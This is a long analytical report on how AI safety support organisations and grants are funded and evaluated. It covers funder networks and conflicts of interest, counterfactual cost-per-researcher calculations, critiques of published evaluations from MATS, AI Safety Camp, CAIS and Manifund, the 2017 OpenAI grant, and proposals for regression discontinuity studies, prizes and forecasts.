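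Critics also have to explain who should pay instead. Under the Great American AI Act, AI companies would hire their own auditors, as companies already do for their accounts. That is a much more direct tie than anything Bass alleges. However, the bill's auditors would need a government licence, which they would presumably risk losing if they were lenient, while a grant-funded evaluator mostly risks its reputation. Licensing might therefore do more for independence than another rule about donors, although it would take years to set up.

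### A small social network

Donating shares to a malaria charity does not remove personal ties such as friendships and marriages. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Coefficient, and Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists him on Coefficient's board. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is a good friend of her brother Dario, who runs the company. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, adds that other Anthropic co-founders took a strong interest in effective altruism when they shared a house in San Francisco. The magazine Spear's reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have promised to give away 10% of their wealth through Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group.

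Shultz dislikes effective altruists' outlook as much as their connections. He thinks they believe they are cleverer than everyone else and so know best where their money should go. Tuna describes some of this freedom to decide as an advantage. She told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that governments have to justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders, while philanthropists face fewer such constraints and can take more risks. She has a point, since AI safety might not exist as a field if early donors had needed public approval. But this freedom also means that people whom these donors overlook have nobody to appeal to.

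The same people may assess an applicant at several funders. Of the 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons, at least six have also judged grants for SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, its successor or Manifund. Hiring also depends on contacts, and in December 2025 Coefficient Giving offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a person it later hired. An anonymous commenter on Transformer claimed that people who join these organisations without believing in AI doom are made to feel crazy or ostracised. This is one complaint, but the career changers who felt that employers mistook unfamiliar vocabulary for a lack of commitment described something similar.

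None of this shows that the network chooses worse people than strangers would. In a field of a few thousand people, most of those who are good at the work will eventually meet. Referral payments can even bring in people from outside the network, because Coefficient offers them to everyone who reads its newsletter.

Some funding routes are fairly open, such as the Alignment Project and BlueDot's small grants. But the largest grants of 2026 mostly went to people the field already knew well, such as the staff of Redwood and Epoch.

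Funders could reduce the problem by recording when an evaluator is a friend, former colleague or relative of an applicant, and having somebody else make the decision. Coefficient could also publish a rule that Karnofsky takes no part in grants to groups that evaluate Anthropic. Such rules would do less for capable applicants whom nobody in the network has met, because they may never be considered for a grant.

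## How the effectiveness of support organisations can be judged

Supporters and critics of the field's growth both make large claims about what support organisations achieve, but neither has much evidence. A donor who gives a fellowship $2m can easily find out how many people it trained, but wants to know whether the money made a disaster less likely, which is far harder to establish.

### From money to lower risk

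| Step | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A fellowship receives $2m | Accounts |
| Activity | 50 people get 12 weeks of mentoring | Attendance records |
| People | 40 of them find jobs in AI safety | Surveys or public career profiles |
| Useful work | One of them invents a better test for deceptive models | Citations and users, then expert opinion |
| Lower risk | A company holds back a dangerous model because of the test | Almost entirely judgement |

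People can count most of what happens in the first three rows, though they may disagree about which jobs belong in AI safety. In the fourth row, they can count papers and citations, but somebody has to judge whether the papers matter. Experts disagree even about famous work. Some think that training models on people's ratings of their answers was a big advance for safety, while others think it mainly helped companies sell more capable systems. The last row concerns catastrophes that were prevented, which nobody can observe.

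Most evaluations therefore measure only people or papers and assume that the later effects follow. This is reasonable if the evaluator states the assumption. But even the number of people who find jobs is a poor measure of what a programme achieved, because some of them would have found those jobs without it.

### The cost of one more researcher

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. For a fellowship, it gives this formula for the cost of each additional researcher:

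cost per additional researcher = cost ÷ (participants × (share who enter the field − share who would have entered anyway))

Take an invented fellowship that costs $2m and trains 50 people, 80% of whom go on to work in AI safety. If 20% would have done so anyway:

$2m ÷ (50 × (0.80 − 0.20)) = $2m ÷ 30 ≈ $67,000

If 50% would have done so anyway:

$2m ÷ (50 × (0.80 − 0.50)) = $2m ÷ 15 ≈ $133,000

The fellowship could truthfully advertise the same 80% in both cases, but each additional researcher costs twice as much in the second. At 70%, the cost would be $400,000. A very selective programme may well have a high cost per additional researcher, because it picks people employers would have wanted anyway.

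The formula should include mentors' time. If each fellow gets three hours a week for 12 weeks, 50 fellows use 1,800 hours, or about one working year. At a salary of $300,000, this raises the cost in the 50% case to about $153,000. But when senior researchers are scarce, their time may be worth much more than their salary. If a year of their work is worth $2m to the field, the cost is $267,000. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so a donor won't find this cost in MATS's budget.

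Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that a placement makes the field bigger only if the employer couldn't have hired somebody equally good. If five of the 15 additional researchers took jobs that equally good outsiders would have filled, only ten are additional, at $200,000 each. She found no programme with published evidence on this. 80,000 Hours came closest, with 15 cases in which it had found a candidate the employer wasn't otherwise considering. The problem is probably worst for junior research jobs, which attract many qualified applicants, and smaller for the generalist jobs that employers struggle to fill.

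Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner, which the formula leaves out. In the 50% case, 25 of the fellows would have joined anyway. If each of them starts six months earlier, the field gains 12.5 years of work. The 15 additional people would contribute 60 years if they each worked for four years, but only 30 if AI took over the research after two. Earlier starts therefore account for a larger share of the benefit if AI advances quickly. Measuring how much sooner fellows start still requires finding out when similar people start work without MATS.

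### What the programmes publish

Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who was new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI to find their published results and checked each figure herself. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

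BlueDot, which has raised $35m, says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni are in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy, gives the numbers behind its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni), but does so in an appeal for donations. Kairos raised $50m on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

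The audit covers only what the programmes have made public. Kidd says Coefficient has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. While working at Coefficient, Hazell wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025) that the return on such programmes surprised him when he examined the numbers. Coefficient may have good evidence, but other donors can't check it, and it is judging its own grants. Publishing an assessment doesn't have to take long. ML4Good responded to the audit by releasing one it had already written for a funder, which included a response rate and a cost per outcome.

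MATS publishes more data on its results than most support organisations. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. According to MATS, 78% of respondents were working on alignment or control, either at an organisation or independently. The share among all surveyed alumni could be anywhere from about 36% (0.78 × 0.46), if no non-respondents were doing this work, to about 90%, if all of them were. Clay's LinkedIn figure, which didn't depend on survey replies, was similar at about 80%, so the missing replies may not have distorted the result much.

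The survey provides weaker evidence of what MATS caused. Of those who answered, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme, but "possibly" could mean almost any likelihood. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are especially likely to have found another way into the field.

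MATS's newest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. In a recruitment post for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows, so probably fewer than a third of alumni replied. An unsigned analysis on a MATS results site breaks down 106 of the replies by cohort. Its table implies that about 101 of these respondents (95%) worked at AI safety organisations, although the accompanying text gives 50–80% or more. The table also implies that about 86 (81%) worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least 81 would have to be in both groups. McAleese, writing at about the same time, counted only 90 safety staff in total at the main AI companies, so the table probably has a coding error.

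The same analysis is wrong about what alumni said had helped them. Its text ranks connections and a stronger CV above learning skills, but in the table 32 people named skills, 30 named their CV and 24 named connections. Non-skill benefits exceed skills only when several are added together.

In a wider analysis of how it selects fellows, MATS (2026) treats the alumni survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact, which seems right. The analysis is more useful on selection, which takes less guesswork to assess. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, and could do either immediately.

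### An outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor. It was the only programme in the audit that had commissioned an outside evaluation and published it in full. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants became researchers because of the camp.

They looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp and had published something since, apart from their camp project and anything that grew out of it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because these people might well have got there alone. That left eight, or 7.9%, and they settled on a range of 5–10%. The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, so each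 new researcher would cost:

| Annual budget | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The evaluation's headline range is $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, which excludes the lowest and highest results. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, those four were 1.6% of all participants, and the cost per researcher would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

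The count of eight is based on a judgement about people's past careers, without a comparison group. Some of the eight might have become researchers without support, and some of the people excluded from the count might have needed it. The calculation also leaves out the value of mentors' time.

The evaluators weren't fully independent either. The camp's organisers paid Arb Research for the work, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. The report cites one of them, Gavin Leech, as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced. The report discloses these ties. Holton, who did the investigation, says he had expected to find that the camp had changed almost nobody's career.

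Despite these faults, the evaluation is easy to challenge, because readers can replace any number and see how the result changes. Few better-funded programmes offer an evaluation like this. Kidd thinks the camp commissioned it because fundraising was going badly, and that richer programmes had little reason to do the same. If he is right, donors could get more evaluations by asking for them before they donate.

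### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models that estimate how much useful research a programme would produce, measured in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI models resistant to deliberate attack. The estimates adjust for the kind of researcher, their ability, topic and career stage, and the chance that they leave AI.

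The centre explained the method with a hypothetical programme. It spends $200,000 on ten students, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Without the programme, none of them would do relevant research.

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1m

The results for real programmes varied enormously:

| Programme | Cost | Estimated research years | Cost of each year |
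|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for school students | $9m | 43 | $209,000 |
| The centre's summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| A university student group | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| A research workshop at a conference | $110,000 | 360 | $306 |
| A social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |

It's hard to believe that a $5,200 party produced 150 years of research. Presumably the model added up a small effect on many established researchers over their careers. The party may have been worth holding, but a donor couldn't fund 1,000 more and expect the same result from each.

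Many of the inputs were first guesses. The centre's staff valued a professor's work at ten times a research scientist's and an engineer's at a tenth of a research scientist's, and they hadn't discussed the figures for Atlas with its main organisers. The results also depend on how the value of research changes over time. The centre assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year it comes later. Work done eight years from now, when a student might finish a PhD, would then be worth 17% as much as work today (0.8⁸). Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because it needs better models to study, would value the same work at 430% of work today (1.2⁸).

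The unit excludes the work of politicians and lobbyists, so a fellowship that placed ten excellent advisers in government would score zero.

The centre called the models a starting point for discussion, and the numbers can't support much more than that. They do help people see where they disagree. The models also weren't just self-promotion, since the centre's own summer course did badly and the centre had already replaced it with another.

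### The Timaeus calculation

A grantmaker that funds new organisations can use follow-on funding as a simpler measure. If other funders later give a project much more, the early grant looks like a good choice. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) uses this measure to argue that one early grant justified its whole regranting programme.

Timaeus studies how abilities and habits develop inside AI models during training. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, its first research funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $455,000 that autumn, and Timaeus raised $599,700 in total that year. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that, although about half of Resolution's founding team came from it:

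$160m × 20% = $32m

$32m ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6m

Manifund had spent about $5.2m on regranting in total, so by this measure Timaeus alone was worth more than all of that spending. This result depends heavily on the 20% figure, since at anything below about 14% the $143,000 would be worth less than $5.2m.

The calculation treats donations like shares in a company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same proportion of itself each year, which makes its value rise in line with the money it raised. But a real investor's stake shrinks whenever a company sells new shares, and Manifund doesn't seem to have allowed for this. If Timaeus sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the early stake would shrink to about half its original size:

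$7.6m × 0.8³ ≈ $3.9m

That no longer covers the regranting budget. On Manifund's own terms, the claim fails if Timaeus is assumed to have sold more than about 12% of its shares a year. Timaeus didn't sell shares, so nobody can say what the right figure is.

Earlier funders may also have influenced later ones. Manifund says public comments from two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. That would be a benefit if Timaeus deserved the money, but it would also make SFF's grant poor evidence that the regrantors judged well, because SFF might have copied their mistake if they had been wrong.

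Another objection is that Manifund chose its best result after seeing how everything turned out. Its regrantors had backed 201 projects by mid-2026. If each project had a 1% chance of joining a hugely funded organisation through luck alone, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87%. Manifund can fairly reply that start-up investors also expect a few winners to pay for the rest, and it did compare Timaeus's return with the cost of the whole programme, including failures. Still, one winner could be luck, and several would be better evidence of good judgement.

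Manifund lists others. Joel Becker gave $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, who later founded Eleos AI, a group that studies whether AI systems could have welfare. Eleos has raised more than $2m. Manifund also made early grants to ChinaTalk, when it was a part-time operation, and to Neuronpedia, whose tools help researchers see what happens inside models. Someone at Manifund asked Claude to rank the grants in hindsight and used the ranking to choose most of the list. This list isn't a fair sample, but Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* also discusses some grants that turned out to be poor fits.

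Other organisations besides Manifund can claim credit for Timaeus. MATS lists it among the start-ups its alumni co-founded. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, has said that MATS probably brought Timaeus's research agenda forward by more than a year, and that Manifund's money let the team start months sooner. If MATS, Manifund and SFF each counted Timaeus as their own success, a donor who added up their impact would count it three times. Hoogland's comments suggest that Manifund mostly contributed a few months of extra time, which could be very valuable but is not the same as creating Timaeus.

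The most basic objection is that the $160m is a cost. A company's investors hope to get their money back from profits, but Coefficient's grant pays for salaries and computing that may not produce anything useful. If Resolution's research fails, a bigger grant only makes the failure more expensive. Follow-on funding shows that other funders believe in a project, but they may be wrong.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

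OpenAI is the clearest example of this problem. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, recommended $30m over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined its board. Open Philanthropy hoped mainly to influence how OpenAI approached safety, and expected that influence to matter more than the money.

The grant to OpenAI may be the most successful in the field's history if judged by follow-on funding. The OpenAI Foundation's stake alone is worth about $130bn. But many people in AI safety think OpenAI has made the world more dangerous by speeding up the race to build powerful AI. If they are right and the grant helped OpenAI grow, the same growth that makes the grant look successful also made it harmful.

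The grant's effect is uncertain. OpenAI had other rich backers and received $1bn from Microsoft in 2019, so it would probably have grown large anyway. Open Philanthropy's support may have mattered more as an endorsement, which could have made it easier for people worried about AI to work at OpenAI.

The board seat could have done good, since a director can ask questions and vote against reckless plans. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Critics think this shows that influence through the board was never worth much. A defender could say that nobody could have known this in 2017, and that OpenAI might have been worse without safety-minded directors. Some OpenAI staff also left to found Anthropic, which some people in the field consider a large benefit and others consider more of the same damage.

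To judge whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had a positive effect, even an evaluator who knew every fact about the grant would need a view on whether a slower OpenAI would have meant a slower race or just a different leader. Better data on jobs and papers doesn't help with this. A grantmaker can, however, write down in advance what would count as failure. Open Philanthropy, for example, could have set conditions under which it would publicly withdraw its support, such as OpenAI releasing a model before agreed safety tests.

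The same doubt applies to training programmes on a smaller scale. MATS reported in 2024 that three alumni of its earlier programmes said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. Two of them were on Anthropic's pretraining team or combined pretraining with alignment. In Clay's data, about 30 fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, compared with roughly 518 in AI safety. For the harm to cancel out the good, the 30 would each have to do, on average, about 17 times as much harm as each safety worker does good. That seems unlikely if everyone's work matters equally, but a few exceptional engineers would be enough to change the answer. Holton and Yagudin avoided the problem by explicitly assuming that more AI safety research is good.

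### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Programmes that score their applicants already have much of what they need for a better evaluation. If a fellowship takes the 50 highest scorers, the people ranked 48th and 53rd are probably about equally able, but only one attends. If those just above the cutoff do much better afterwards than those just below it, the fellowship is probably the reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

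Thomas-Walters proposes counting how many applicants on each side of the cutoff work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Most careers are visible online, so the study wouldn't depend on surveys. She argues that scores close to the cutoff are mostly noise. In one exercise, a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who had since done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

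The main difficulty is small sample sizes. Suppose 80% of 60 fellows enter the field, compared with 60% of 60 people who narrowly missed out. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. With 15 people in each group, the margin is about 32 points, so the study couldn't distinguish a very good programme from a useless one. Most programmes would have to pool their data.

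MATS is big enough to start studying the effect of its fellowship. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list, who are an obvious comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect because mentors choose the fellows, so there is no single cut-off score, and those on the waiting list may have had weaknesses that the mentors noticed. Some will also have joined other fellowships. In those cases the study would compare MATS with its rivals, which is useful but doesn't show what fellowships achieve as a group.

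Fenton, who directs strategy at the Centre for Effective Altruism, raised a different objection. If one person in a cohort of 60 does half the good, a study of borderline applicants will miss most of the programme's impact, because that person probably wasn't a borderline applicant. He worried that people would see no clear effect and conclude that the programme didn't work. But the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. And a donor deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs to know about borderline applicants, because they would fill those places.

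A programme could measure its effect more reliably by admitting its clear favourites as usual, then drawing lots among 40 borderline applicants for the last 20 places. Kidd opposes randomising MATS admissions because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. He also fears that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time, and notes that results take 6 to 18 months. These are good objections to randomising a whole cohort, but they are weaker against a lottery among applicants the mentors would be equally happy to take.

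Careers programmes have run randomised trials before. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes trials of a one-hour advice call and a nine-week online course. The organisation preregistered the trials but warned that problems with the method limited the conclusions that could be drawn. An AI safety programme with far more money could presumably run similar trials.

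Whichever comparison a programme uses, it should register its measures before looking at the data. Otherwise it could run the study privately and publish only a flattering result. Somebody who doesn't know which applicants were admitted should classify their careers. A small organisation can publish targets beforehand, as Catalyze did for its incubator, though the targets it chose were badly matched. Paying each of the 63 people on MATS's waiting list $50 to answer a survey would cost only $3,150. The programme would need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their data, and could ask for consent on the application form.

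An outside reviewer would make the result more credible. Kidd would like to see an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety, but thinks it would need people with a deep understanding of the field, whom grantmakers are already struggling to hire. One commenter replied that such people often have no training in evaluation. To address this, an experienced evaluator could work with a researcher from a part of the field that doesn't compete for the same grants.

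### Prizes and forecasts

Some funders would prefer to pay for results after seeing them. In an impact market, investors fund projects early, and a donor later buys the "impact" of the ones that worked. Investors who choose well make money and can back more projects. Manifund says its regranting budgets already work a bit like this, because they reward people for good past work.

Judging a finished project is easier than predicting how one will turn out, but somebody still has to decide what it was worth, and people can disagree about that for years, as they have about the OpenAI grant. Prizes can also encourage dangerous projects. Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $1m worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 worth of harm. On average it does $350,000 of net harm. An investor who gets the full $1m if it succeeds and pays nothing for the harm would still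 get back $100,000 on average. The donor would need to refuse prizes to reckless projects, even those that turned out well.

Forecasts can help funders judge a project before they pay for it. In July 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how likely various AI safety projects were to achieve a particular result at different levels of funding, including none. The difference in likelihood between two levels is the estimated counterfactual impact of the extra money. If a project had a 12% chance of success with no grant and 15% with $500,000, the grant would add three percentage points, at a cost of about $16.7m per additional expected success.

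The results have to be specific enough to check. Forethought succeeds if, by the end of 2028, two official documents from governments or leading AI companies use its new work as a basis for action. Tarbell succeeds if official government documents or proceedings twice cite journalism it has supported. These tests are clear but narrow. FutureSearch notes that many labs and government institutes already use Transluce's tools privately but rarely credit toolmakers publicly, so Transluce could improve a lot of safety testing and still fail its test.

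The exercise can also correct outdated funding appeals. Apart Research had told donors that its funding would end in mid-2025, but FutureSearch found it still running a year later with about four full-time staff, so donors were deciding how large Apart should be rather than whether it would survive. FutureSearch also thought the money behind Resolution had greatly reduced what another small grant could add at Timaeus.

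After a few years, anyone will be able to check whether the projects that FutureSearch gave a 15% chance of success succeeded about 15% of the time. Checking how much difference the money made is harder, because each project gets only one level of funding. FutureSearch could be right about how often funded projects succeed and still be badly wrong about how many would have succeeded without the grant.
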